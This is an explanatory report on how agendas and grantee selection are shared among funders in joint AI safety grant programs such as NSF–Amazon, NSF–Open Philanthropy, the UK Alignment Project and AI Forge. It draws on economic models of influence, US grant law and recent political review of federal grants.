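# Who sets the agenda and chooses the grantees in jointly funded AI safety programs

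## How a jointly funded AI safety call is made

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems reliable, under human control and unlikely to do serious harm. Governments, philanthropic foundations and AI companies fund it, sometimes jointly. In a joint program, a public agency typically runs the grant program, a foundation or company covers part of the cost, and researchers, mostly at universities, compete for the money.

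Joint funding makes a public budget go further and can bring in expertise or computing power that an agency lacks. It also brings together funders with different interests. A company that sells AI systems has a stake in which of their faults researchers look for. A foundation may have settled views about which dangers matter most. The agency has to answer for the public money it spends. It therefore matters who decides what researchers in such a program may study and who chooses the grantees.

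The central document is the call, the published text that invites grant proposals and sets their scope and rules. US agencies use the term "solicitation". A co-funder is a foundation, company or other body that helps pay for a program that someone else leads. A minority funder is a co-funder that pays less than half the cost. Agenda setting means deciding which research questions a program will consider, before anyone judges a proposal.

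### Four programs and their money

The oldest of the main cases is the Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran with Amazon. It funded research on bias and transparency in AI systems, at the edge of what people now call AI safety. In Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*, Henry Kautz, the NSF division director who oversaw the program, said each funder planned to contribute about $10 million over three years, so Amazon would pay about half. The first call, NSF (2019), and the last, NSF (2021), each anticipated $7.6 million in awards. Three rounds of that size would total about $23 million, close to the planned $20 million combined, so the $7.6 million probably includes both funders' money.

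In 2023 NSF opened a second joint program, this time with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, a foundation whose giving Open Philanthropy advises. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two fiscal years for research on machine-learning systems for which developers can provide rigorous evidence of safety. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, of up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy recorded a $5 million grant to NSF, for NSF to pass on to the researchers.

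The Alignment Project has many more funders and is led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI launched it in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The fund began with £15 million and a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI named the first 60 grantees at the same time. Applications for that round had closed in September 2025, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely.

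AI Forge, the newest case, began in June 2026. NSF developed it with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of War, in collaboration with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The program supports university research on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs), control of AI systems, and robustness against deliberate attack. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the calls and contracts as an intermediary, a body that runs a grant program for its funders.

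| Program | Dates | Funders | Money | What the funders have not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI | Calls from 2019 to 2021 | NSF, Amazon | About $10 million planned from each over three years | Amazon's payment to each project |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Deadlines in 2023 and 2024 | NSF, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | $20 million in all; recorded Open Philanthropy grant of $5 million | A full division of the $20 million |
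| Alignment Project | Launch in July 2025; first grants in February 2026 | UK AISI with other governments, foundations, investors and companies | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026; £5.6 million from OpenAI | Most partners' cash shares |
| AI Forge | Launch in June 2026 | DARPA, NSF and other US government sponsors | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle | The program total and every sponsor's share |

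Without the figures missing from the last column, nobody can judge whether a funder got more influence than it paid for. The fairness program comes closest to full disclosure, but NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warns that the public list of awards includes only NSF's portion of each budget. Open Philanthropy's $5 million would be a quarter of the $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems if it was the whole outside contribution and NSF counted it in that total, but the call is unclear on both points.

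OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is about 21 percent of the total. Amazon Web Services' share is harder to calculate. According to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), it offered £5 million in cloud credits. At face value that equals a third of the launch fund, but AISI has not explained whether its totals include the credits, and credits usually cost a cloud company less to provide than their list price.

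AI companies' share of AI Forge's funding cannot be calculated because it is unclear whether they will contribute cash, computing, access to their models or only advice. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the program's online platform, lists thirteen government sponsors and no companies. But NSF says a forum of industry, university and government participants will "identify, fund and manage" the research.

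### From agreement to award

A joint call starts with an agreement in which the funders settle the broad topic, the sums, and what each of them may see or decide later. A co-funder probably has the most bargaining power at this point, because it can still decide not to contribute. Funders that join later have less to bargain over. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, were not among the launch partners of the Alignment Project. AISI announced them together with the first grants, five months after the application deadline.

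Next, someone sets the scope. For AI Forge, the sponsoring agencies did this in a report on critical AI challenges, which DARPA (2026) says is meant to inform the research agenda for defense, intelligence and the wider research enterprise. The report came out before any call, and each university proposal must address one of the published challenges. AISI set its own research agenda for the Alignment Project, and The Alignment Project describes a deliberate focus on areas that its staff think the AI safety community underrates. AISI also appointed outside experts who, according to UK AISI, "will guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. A co-funder could influence this stage by proposing topics, commenting on a draft agenda or suggesting advisers. DARPA offers leading AI companies a similar kind of influence. DARPA's *AI Forge* says that taking part will let them help shape how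 people verify the next generation of AI systems.

Drafters turn the scope into rules by writing scope clauses, which state what research is and isn't eligible. For example, a clause in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call excludes research on securing learning systems against adversaries, so even an excellent proposal on that subject was ineligible. Drafters can also create an earmarked track, a part of the call with its own topic and reserved money. A co-funder can affect every proposal by getting a single sentence into the call or keeping one out.

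It is hard to trace afterwards who influenced the drafting of a call. Between 2019 and 2021, the list of topics in the fairness call grew to include participatory design and algorithmic advances, among other things. NSF, Amazon, or researchers who had applied in earlier rounds may have wanted the additions, but the 2019 and 2021 texts don't show who did.

Eligibility rules determine who may apply, and a co-funder can narrow or widen them. Some partners in the Alignment Project widened them. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that certain funders will accept applications from for-profit companies. AI Forge is much stricter and takes proposals only from US universities and military academies. Eligibility rules can also exclude people tied to a co-funder. NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from any part in a Safe Learning-Enabled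 Systems proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. NSF was less strict in the fairness program, where by 2021 people with Amazon ties could join a project if they held a primary post elsewhere and acted only in that role.

After proposals arrive at NSF, a program officer, who is an agency employee, chooses the reviewers, weighs their advice and recommends awards. In this process, called merit review, usually three to ten outside experts assess each proposal against published criteria. They consider its intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society, along with any criteria particular to the program. Experts from different schools of thought disagree about what good safety research looks like, so a co-funder with a say over the reviewers could influence the results without changing any scores.

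The four programs differ most openly in the role they give co-funders in scoring. Amazon could neither take part in the fairness reviews nor watch them. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were observers, co-funders that may watch the review and read its papers but not score or vote. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, any funder in the project's coalition may score applications by its own criteria. A funder that scores has direct influence, while any influence an observer has would have to be indirect, for instance through what it learns about the field or through staff who know that it is watching.

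At the decision stage, an NSF program officer recommends each award to a division director, and after that only a grants and agreements officer can commit the money. A selection board makes the Alignment Project's funding decisions, and a governing council makes AI Forge's. A co-funder with a seat on such a body has a vote, and one without a seat may still be able to withhold its own contribution from a project it dislikes.

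A jointly funded call can eliminate most applicants before the final decision. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, and AISI shortlisted 101. Roughly seven in eight applicants were therefore eliminated at the first stage, when AISI's own research sponsors (staff who later help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals) judged brief expressions of interest. The panel and the board then chose 60 projects from those that remained.

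Finally, grantees report their results. NSF shares information from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems project reports with both outside funders. In the fairness program, NSF did not share its project reports with Amazon but let Amazon require reports and meetings of its own. A co-funder can no longer change who won at this stage, but it can learn which lines of work are going well and use that knowledge in the next agreement.

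### Control on paper and control in practice

The question of who runs a joint program has two parts. The first is who has formal authority, economists' term for the recognized right to make a decision. For most of the stages above, the answer is in writing. For example, NSF explicitly reserves the award decisions for itself in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call.

Control over grants also depends on who shapes the options. Real authority, meaning effective control over a decision, often lies with whoever has the relevant knowledge. NSF chose the winners in that program, but the proposals were written to fit a call that, by NSF's account, builds on the joint goals of all three funders. If Open Philanthropy supplied some of those goals, it influenced the results without voting on any proposal.

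That "if" is the difficulty. A foundation may pay an agency to do something new, or it may find an agency that already wants what the foundation wants and help it do more. The finished call could read the same either way. Telling the two apart means asking what the agency would have done without the money, which no single document can answer. Several kinds of evidence bear on it:

- Economic theory identifies the conditions under which a small contribution could move a large program.
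- Law settles who may commit public money and how much of that power an agency may share.
- Program procedures reveal what each funder was entitled to see and do, assuming that staff followed them.
- The wording of calls establishes which research was eligible, though seldom who wanted it that way.
- Information about review panels can show whose expertise and whose connections bore on the scores, where the agency releases names.
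- Award records make it possible to compare a program's portfolio, the whole set of projects it has funded, with the portfolios of programs that used public money alone.
- Studies of scientists measure how far researchers change their subjects when a funder offers money for new ones.

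## Why a small contribution could move a large program, in theory

Economists have long studied how one party can influence a decision that formally belongs to another. Their standard models deal with local referendums, company hierarchies and sales agents, so they need some adapting to fit research grants. The models suggest that a minority funder could get the outcome it wants by controlling what the agency is offered, by knowing more than the agency, or by outbidding other funders.

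### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level, such as last year's budget or zero. The official wants the largest possible budget and knows what the voters want, so the official proposes the most expensive budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

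The official gains more from this power when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters will turn down an expensive new bridge if the old one is sound, but if the old one is falling apart, they will approve a far bigger bridge than they would have chosen themselves. The official's power also depends on having no competition, because voters who could choose a cheaper design would do so.

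In a joint program, the co-funder could make the offer by telling the agency that it will contribute if the call covers certain topics. The agency could then accept or run the program alone.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agency gains 1 unit of value from each extra $1 million and loses 1 unit for each step the call's scope moves away from the one it prefers. A co-funder offers $5 million on condition that the scope moves *d* steps. The agency gains 5 − *d* if it accepts and 0 if it refuses, so the offer can move the scope by up to five steps. At exactly five the agency is indifferent, so a careful co-funder would ask for slightly less.

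If another foundation offers $3 million with no conditions, refusing the first offer is worth 3 units. The agency will then accept the first offer only if 5 − *d* is at least 3, so it will concede at most two steps for the same $5 million. The agency will concede more if its fallback is worse. If it would have to cancel the program without a partner, and canceling would leave it 3 units worse off, it would concede up to eight steps.

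The co-funder gets up to five steps for its $5 million whether the agency is spending $15 million or $150 million, because the calculation does not include the size of the public budget. This is the basic reason a small contribution could move a large program. But it assumes that the agency loses the same amount per step in both cases, and moving the scope of a larger program affects more public money. If the loss per step grew in proportion to the budget, the agency would lose 10 units per step in the $150 million program, and $5 million would not be enough to get even one step.

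Which assumption is more accurate probably depends on what the funder requests. An agency gives up little by adding a topic to a long list, however large the program, whereas excluding a whole field restricts how it can spend the entire budget. A minority funder should therefore find it easier to get something into a call for proposals than to keep something out.

The agency can also make the offer. Suppose the co-funder would pay $5 million for any call that moves at least two steps in its direction. Both sides would then accept anything from two steps to five. The call moves five steps if the co-funder can make a final offer, but only two if the agency can. An agency that drafts the call before looking for partners is in the stronger position. Late joiners such as OpenAI and Microsoft in the Alignment Project would have had to accept that round's call as written, unless private talks began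 much earlier.

In real negotiations, the two sides usually exchange drafts and can make counterproposals instead of facing one final offer, so the result will often fall between the extremes.

### Knowing more than the agency

A co-funder may not need to set any conditions if the agency relies on its advice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modeled a superior who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who looks for good ones. Neither knows at first which projects are good, and some would be very bad for each of them, so both put effort into learning more instead of picking at random. If the superior learns enough, she picks her own favorite. If she learns nothing but the subordinate recommends a project, she does best to approve it, even though she might have chosen a different one with full knowledge. The subordinate then has real authority,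 while the superior has only formal authority.

If the superior becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose an agency's program officer can judge 40 percent of the topics for a new AI safety call without help, and a co-funder's specialists can judge 80 percent. If these chances are independent, the co-funder would effectively decide 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, of the topics. If the agency hired its own specialist and could then judge 80 percent, the co-funder's share would fall to 16 percent.

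Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate gains real authority when the superior has too much to supervise or must decide quickly. Both conditions plausibly apply to a small government team writing a call for proposals in a fast-moving technical field. The superior could check everything, but subordinates who expect her to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. An agency might therefore accept some loss of control to get useful advice.

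The superior defers only when the two sides' interests overlap enough for a recommendation to be better than nothing, and she investigates more when they overlap less. An agency should therefore check a company's suggestions more carefully when the research is about the company's products. A foundation with no products to sell may meet less resistance, although its views about which dangers matter can differ just as much from the agency's.

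Money plays no direct part in this argument. A contribution may get a co-funder into discussions of the draft, but an unpaid adviser in those discussions could have just as much real authority. The agency can also be the better-informed party. NSF probably knows more than most foundations about university researchers and how to review their proposals, and a co-funder might approve NSF's plans for that reason.

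### Several funders and one agency

An agency with several partners has to consider what each of them wants. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyzes situations in which several principals, the parties who want something done, separately offer rewards to one agent who acts for all of them. The agent responds to the sum of the rewards. Principals who coordinate their offers count as one, so ten funders that agree on a joint position can bargain like a single large funder.

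Funders who don't coordinate may pay for too little of what they all want. Bernheim and Whinston showed that, under certain conditions, each principal (here, a funder) weighs the full extra cost of rewarding more effort against only its own share of the benefit. A joint program might therefore do too little careful follow-up of grantees, since every funder would like it but each can hope that another will pay.

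*Common Agency* leaves out bribes and campaign contributions, because the people who offer them have no right to impose terms and must bargain with the decision-maker. A co-funder is in much the same position, so a better fit is the model in Bernheim and Whinston's companion paper, *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986). In that model, each interested party offers a menu of payments, one for each possible decision, and the decision-maker chooses the decision that yields the best total.

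Suppose a company values a call on topic A at $5 million and a foundation values a call on topic B at $4 million. Neither cares about the other's topic, and each values a mixed call at $3 million. The agency cares only about the total contribution. The mixed call is worth $6 million to the two funders together, more than either alternative, so in the equilibria the authors consider most plausible, the agency writes the mixed call. Each funder pays the value the other loses because of its participation. Without the company, the foundation would get a call it values at $4 million instead of $3 million, so the company pays $1 million. The foundation likewise pays $2 million, because without it the company would get a call it values at $5 million instead of $3 million.

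The foundation pays twice as much as the company, yet both get the same compromise, so contributions can be a poor measure of influence. The agency also benefits from the disagreement, because it collects $3 million, whereas two funders who both wanted topic A would not have had to outbid anyone. An agency that wants to protect its own agenda therefore has a reason to look for partners whose views differ.

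In an extension of the model, a party has more influence if it can reward the decision-maker at a lower cost to itself. A cloud company that pays in computing credits may have this advantage. If £5 million in credits cost the company £2.5 million and the agency considered them worth £5 million, the company could offer the agency twice as much as a cash donor could at the same cost.

Two of the model's assumptions fit grant programs poorly. It assumes that every funder knows what the others want, and that value passes freely between the parties. But a program officer cannot personally keep a contribution and may value it quite differently from the donor. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) drops the second assumption in a version for government policy making. In both versions, researchers and the public make no offers, so their interests count only as far as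 the agency or a funder cares about them.

### When the agency already agrees

The budget of the division that negotiates a joint call is a better guide to a co-funder's bargaining power than the budget of the whole agency. NSF spends billions of dollars a year, so it can turn down a $5 million contribution with almost no effect on its total, which is a good reason to doubt that co-funders steer much. But the people negotiating the call may work in one division with far less to spend, and for them $5 million could decide whether a program happens at all.

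A more basic objection is that funders choose their partners. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) tried to explain why lobbyists in the US Congress spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which would be strange if the aim were to change minds. They argued that most lobbying is a subsidy. Legislators have too little time and staff for all the causes they care about, so a lobbyist who supplies research, drafts and political intelligence helps an ally do more for a shared cause. The legislator appears to be working for the lobbyist but is pursuing her own goals. Hall and Deardorff accepted that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but thought the conditions for it were uncommon.

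A foundation following this strategy would look for the agency whose staff most wanted an AI safety program, and would not have to demand anything.

We can distinguish steering from prior agreement by imagining a donor who gives the agency the same amount of money but has no opinions about research. If the agency would have written the same call for that donor, there was prior agreement. If the co-funder's conditions or advice changed the call, there was steering. Even with prior agreement, the money may have had an effect, because the agency might not have written a call without it.

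A second illustration, also with invented shares, separates the effect on public spending from the question of steering. A co-funder adds $5 million to $15 million of public money. If 60 percent of the public money would have gone to the same work anyway, the partnership redirected the other 40 percent, or $6 million. That is $1.20 of public money for each private dollar. The result is very sensitive to the assumed share:

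| Public money that would have gone to the same work anyway | Public money redirected | Redirected per private dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $15 million | $3.00 |
| 30% | $10.5 million | $2.10 |
| 60% | $6 million | $1.20 |
| 80% | $3 million | $0.60 |
| 100% | $0 | $0.00 |

The amounts match one reading of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems budget, but no budget document records the share in the left column.

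The redirected amount can be negative. Hall and Deardorff pointed out that a legislator who receives a simple gift of help on one issue can move some of her own effort to others, and an agency can do the same with money. If it had planned to spend all $15 million on the work, but accepted the $5 million and moved $3 million of its own to another field, the work would receive $17 million instead of $20 million. Each private dollar would displace 60 cents of public money. A matching grant reduces this risk because the agency has to put in its own money to get the co-funder's.

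Even $3.00 of public money per private dollar would not prove that the co-funder steered the program. A program officer may have wanted an AI safety program for years and lacked the money to make one worthwhile. The co-funder's offer would then redirect public money toward work the agency already preferred. Redirecting money also doesn't necessarily change the research, since that depends on how far researchers change their subjects in response to funding.

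### Signs that would separate the two

Researchers who study campaign donations have long faced the same ambiguity, because politicians tend to vote the way their donors want, but donors also give to politicians who already agree with them.

Bronars and Lott (1997), in *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?*, studied members of the US House of Representatives who served between 1977 and 1990. Those who planned to retire no longer needed donations and received far fewer. Among retiring members who had received money from labor groups, for example, labor donations fell by 84 percent on average between their second-to-last and last terms. If donations had been buying votes, retiring members should have moved away from their donors' positions. They mostly did not, apart from small effects among some recipients of conservative and national security money. Bronars and Lott concluded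 that donors were supporting people who already shared their views.

A similar test for joint grant programs would compare an agency's calls for proposals before and after a partner leaves. If the agency then dropped the topics the partner favored, that would suggest the partner had been steering the program. The test would need comparable programs that kept their partners or never had any, since an agency may also narrow a call because it has less to spend or the field has moved on.

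The models suggest other signs as well:

| Evidence | Expected under steering | Expected under prior agreement | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency plans from before the talks | The partner's topics are missing | The same topics are already there | Staff may have written the plans to attract the partner |
| Drafts of the call | The scope moves toward the partner's priorities after it comments | The scope hardly moves | Staff may leave out anything they expect the partner to reject |
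| Terms of the agreement | Payment depends on scope | The money comes with few conditions | A condition may only repeat what the agency wanted |
| The agency's alternatives | The scope moves further when the agency has no other partner or would have to cancel | Alternatives make little difference | Agencies with few alternatives may differ in other ways |
| Later calls without the partner | The partner's topics disappear | The topics stay | Advice can change an agency's views permanently |

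The drafts would probably be the most informative, because they can show a sentence changing after a particular comment. Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate as one measure of real authority. Outsiders with the drafts could similarly count how often an agency rejected a co-funder's suggestions. But Aghion and Tirole warned that people censor themselves when they expect a refusal. If the agency accepted every suggestion, the co-funder may have been very powerful, or it may have asked only for things it knew the agency would accept.

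The "partner leaves" test can detect topics that an agency included only for the money, but it would miss a co-funder that persuaded the agency's staff, since they would keep writing the same kind of call after the partner left. Detecting this influence requires records from before the partnership began.

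## US law on who may decide a federal grant

US law limits how much of a decision an agency may share. Federal officials must make the final choice of grantees, but they have much more freedom to take outside advice about what a call for proposals should cover. These laws are public, but funders rarely publish the drafts and private agreements that could show whether a co-funder steered a program.

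### Why an official has to decide

Congress decides how much money federal agencies may spend and for what purposes. It holds officials responsible for that spending, which would be difficult if private parties could commit the money.

The courts have let private parties help agencies as long as officials stay in charge. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission rely on a private corporation's projections when setting the charges that telecommunications companies pay into a telephone and internet subsidy fund, because the commission kept the final decision. The case did not involve grants, but a co-funder that advises NSF has a role roughly similar to the corporation's.

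The law on inherently governmental functions, the work that only federal employees may do, also separates advice from decisions. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines such a function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The definition normally excludes giving officials advice, recommendations or ideas. 2011 guidance from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy lists choosing grant recipients and determining agency policy as inherently governmental functions.

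Both texts are mainly about outsourcing work to contractors, so they apply to co-funders only by analogy. By that analogy, a foundation could write a list of topics for NSF, but an NSF official would have to decide whether to adopt it.

Only a grants and agreements officer can commit NSF's money. As NSF warned in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, even a detailed budget discussion with a program officer does not commit it. A university that starts spending before the grants officer signs does so at its own risk. A co-funder's promise to a researcher would not bind NSF either. The officer's signature protects NSF against unauthorized spending, but it does little to protect the choice of topics from outside influence, because the officer reviews business, financial and policy questions after program staff have approved the science.

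### What a donor may attach to a gift

Federal agencies generally have to hand outside money to the Treasury unless Congress has allowed them to keep it. Congress gave NSF that permission in 42 U.S.C. § 1870(f), which lets it use donations that come "without restriction other than that they be used in furtherance of" one or more of its general purposes.

On a strict reading, a donor cannot restrict a gift to AI safety, because that subject is much narrower than a general purpose such as supporting basic research. A looser reading would allow a donor to name any subject that serves such a purpose. The statute's history favors the strict reading. In 2007, Congress added an exception for donations to specific prize competitions in basic research. That exception would have been largely unnecessary if donors could already choose a competition.

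The difference matters for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems because the outside money seems to have gone through NSF. NSF's sample acknowledgment for grantees includes the phrase "funds provided to the National Science Foundation by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures". NSF's lawyers may have accepted the looser reading, or NSF may have committed itself to the program separately, so that the gift formally carried no restriction. NSF can also enter into "contracts or other arrangements" for research, but that provision is a weaker basis for a restricted gift because it covers getting research done, not accepting money.

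Amazon may have avoided the problem by paying the researchers separately, since money that never reaches NSF is not a donation to NSF. NSF's public list of fairness awards does not include Amazon's money, which suggests that Amazon did pay them separately.

Even the strict reading leaves a donor with bargaining power, because it limits the conditions on a gift but not the donor's reasons for giving. A foundation could read a draft call, mention the changes it would like, and then decide whether to donate. If NSF made the changes to get the money, the gift could still have no formal conditions.

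The donor would have less leverage after it had paid. It could not demand a refund if NSF funded a project it disliked, and a contractual veto over individual awards would be hard to defend. The provision therefore limits a donor more during selection than during drafting, when the donor can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer without putting it in writing.

Congress also lets NSF use unpaid volunteers, so NSF faces no general ban on free help from outsiders, potentially including a co-funder's specialists. Ethics rules could still limit what a particular volunteer may do.

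### Conflicts of interest, panels and confidentiality

The main federal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that they know affects their own financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or an organization with which the employee is discussing a job also count. Making a recommendation counts as taking part. Without a waiver, an NSF program officer negotiating for a job at Amazon could not legally recommend a grant that would affect Amazon's finances.

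A single grant is clearly a particular matter. A call open to researchers at hundreds of universities may be too general to count as one, so the statute probably gives less protection when officials choose topics.

Section 208 applies to a co-funder's staff only if the government appoints them, and to outside reviewers only if the agency has made them special government employees, a category of temporary staff. NSF therefore has its own conflict rules, which require reviewers to disclose ties to applicants, such as a shared employer or recent joint papers. In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF made applicants list everyone involved in a project, including unpaid collaborators, to help staff select reviewers.

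These rules mainly cover a reviewer's ties to the people and institutions behind a proposal. A reviewer with large grants from Open Philanthropy would not necessarily have a conflict of interest in judging a proposal from an unrelated university, even though Open Philanthropy helped pay for the program.

Review panels also come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which applies when an agency sets up or uses a group with outside members to get collective advice. The act calls for a charter, a fairly balanced membership and safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests. NSF usually closes panel meetings to the public to protect applicants' unpublished ideas. The act does not explicitly ban a co-funder's employees from a panel, so NSF's decision to keep Amazon out of the fairness reviews went further than the act required.

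Drafting a call for proposals rarely triggers the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Two funders can negotiate in private, and officials can consult outsiders one at a time, without creating an advisory committee. The act would probably apply if NSF brought several companies together and asked them for a joint recommendation on what a call should cover.

Proposals often contain ideas that a competitor could use. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and similar confidential information without legal authority. A co-funder's staff are not federal employees, so any duty they have to keep a proposal secret comes mainly from the terms on which NSF gives them access. Those terms are especially important when the co-funder is a company that does similar research. NSF also treats reviews as confidential and removes reviewers' names before sending them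 to applicants.

### Political review since August 2025

In August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. It told each agency head to designate a senior appointee to create a process for reviewing new funding calls and discretionary grants, which are grants whose recipients the agency chooses. The reviews are meant to keep both consistent with agency priorities and the national interest. Senior appointees are people appointed by the president, noncareer members of the Senior Executive Service, or high-ranking employees in Schedule C, a category for political staff. NSF's career program officers, division directors and grants officers do not qualify.

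Peer review at NSF was already advisory before the order, because program officers could recommend against the proposals reviewers favored. The order let political appointees overrule both the reviewers and the career staff, and told them to use their own judgment instead of routinely accepting recommendations. An appointee can now stop a call for proposals before publication or reject an award that everyone else supports, whether or not a private funder is involved.

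Career staff may keep more power than the order implies. NSF makes thousands of awards a year, and a few appointees cannot study them all. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that overloaded superiors will often defer to subordinates who know more. Appointees will find it much easier to notice a politically sensitive topic than to judge whether a new method for verifying neural networks is promising. Political review will therefore probably have the most effect on subjects the administration dislikes, while program officers keep much of their real authority over technical choices.

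A co-funder also has a less predictable partner. The co-funder may spend months agreeing with program staff on the scope of a call, only for an appointee to reject it. The appointee can limit private influence by removing a clause that a foundation negotiated, but is also another person for a well-connected company to lobby.

#### How it has worked at NSF

The clearest evidence of political involvement at NSF comes from the cancellation of existing grants. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes federal records on the role of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, in starting terminations across NSF. The records also indicate that the White House flagged awards to cut. This suggests that people outside NSF could influence which grants continued. It is not evidence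 of how NSF has reviewed new calls under the executive order, because the cancellations began in April 2025, before the order.

Lawsuits over canceled grants have had mixed results. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ordered NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. In August, in a case about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Supreme Court let a challenge to NIH's underlying guidance continue in an ordinary federal court, but concluded that challenges to canceled grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles claims for money against the government. Applicants rejected because of political review may find it harder to sue, since they have no existing award to defend.

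#### The proposed grant rule

In May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed to put the order's requirements into the regulations for federal grants. NSF and other agencies joined the proposal. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would require program goals to match administration priorities as well as the purposes Congress set. Senior appointees would review awards before agencies issued them, and peer review would remain advisory.

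*Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026), a summary by Covington lawyers in Inside Government Contracts, explains that the review would check whether each award advances "the President's policy priorities". Agencies could also end a grant without a hearing if it no longer served their priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". A four-year safety project could therefore lose its funding if priorities changed in its second year. A co-funder that paid the researchers directly could keep paying its own part, but one that had donated its share to NSF would have no obvious way to save the project.

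A new call like the one on AI fairness would probably face particular scrutiny. OMB wants agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever it is relevant to federal awards. Under that doctrine, a policy can be illegal discrimination because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. Research on algorithmic bias often measures unequal effects between groups. Studying those effects is different from imposing legal liability for them, but an appointee might still decide that the subject conflicts with the president's priorities, even if Amazon offered to pay half the cost.

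OMB argues that grant programs have drifted from the purposes Congress authorized and that officials need to supervise them more closely. It cites a 2024 report by a Senate committee's Republican staff, which classed more than 10 percent of a sample of over 3,000 NSF grants as questionable projects promoting diversity or "neo-Marxist perspectives". That classification depends heavily on what the staff considered questionable. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that political review has already delayed grants, and that an appointee could use the president's priorities as a pretext for punishing an applicant.

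Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported almost half a million responses to the proposal and threats to sue over it. Congress then barred the government from finalizing the rule, or a substantially similar one, through December 11, 2026, in Section 157 of a temporary spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act 2027* (2026). According to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), the Senate passed the bill 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on September 2.

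In early December 2026, it was unclear whether the pause would continue. In *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), AIBS urged scientists to write to their representatives. According to another advocacy page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, none of the proposed funding bills would extend the pause. The pause applies to the rule but not the executive order, so appointees can keep reviewing calls and awards.

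The White House has also considered going further at NIH. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities describes a possible order creating an outside committee of political appointees that could veto research grants. *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026) reported that the White House was retreating from an order on NIH grants but that it could return in a new form.

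### Legal limits at each stage

Legal limits on a co-funder are generally stricter for choosing grantees than for drafting the call for proposals. The table lists the main rules for an NSF grant program, including those that apply to federal staff or reviewers and affect a co-funder only indirectly.

| Rule | Drafting the call | Reviewing proposals | Selecting grantees | Reporting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
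| NSF Act on donations | Limits formal conditions on a gift, but not suggestions | No direct limit | Makes a donor's veto hard to defend | No direct limit |
| Grants officer's authority | No direct limit | No direct limit | Prevents a co-funder from committing NSF's money | No direct limit |
| Inherently governmental functions, by analogy | Outsiders may advise, but an official must decide | Outsiders may advise | Reserves the choice for federal employees | Outsiders may gather information |
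| 18 U.S.C. 208 | Binds federal staff if the call is specific enough | Binds federal staff and any reviewers appointed as such | Binds federal staff | Binds federal staff who decide on further funding |
| NSF's reviewer rules | No direct limit | Would bind a co-funder's employee who served as a reviewer | No direct limit | Reviewers must still keep proposals confidential |
| Federal Advisory Committee Act | Applies if outsiders give advice as a group | Covers review panels | Panels may only advise | Rarely applies |
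| Confidentiality law | Rarely matters before proposals arrive | Limits what NSF may share | Limits what NSF may share | Can protect unpublished results |
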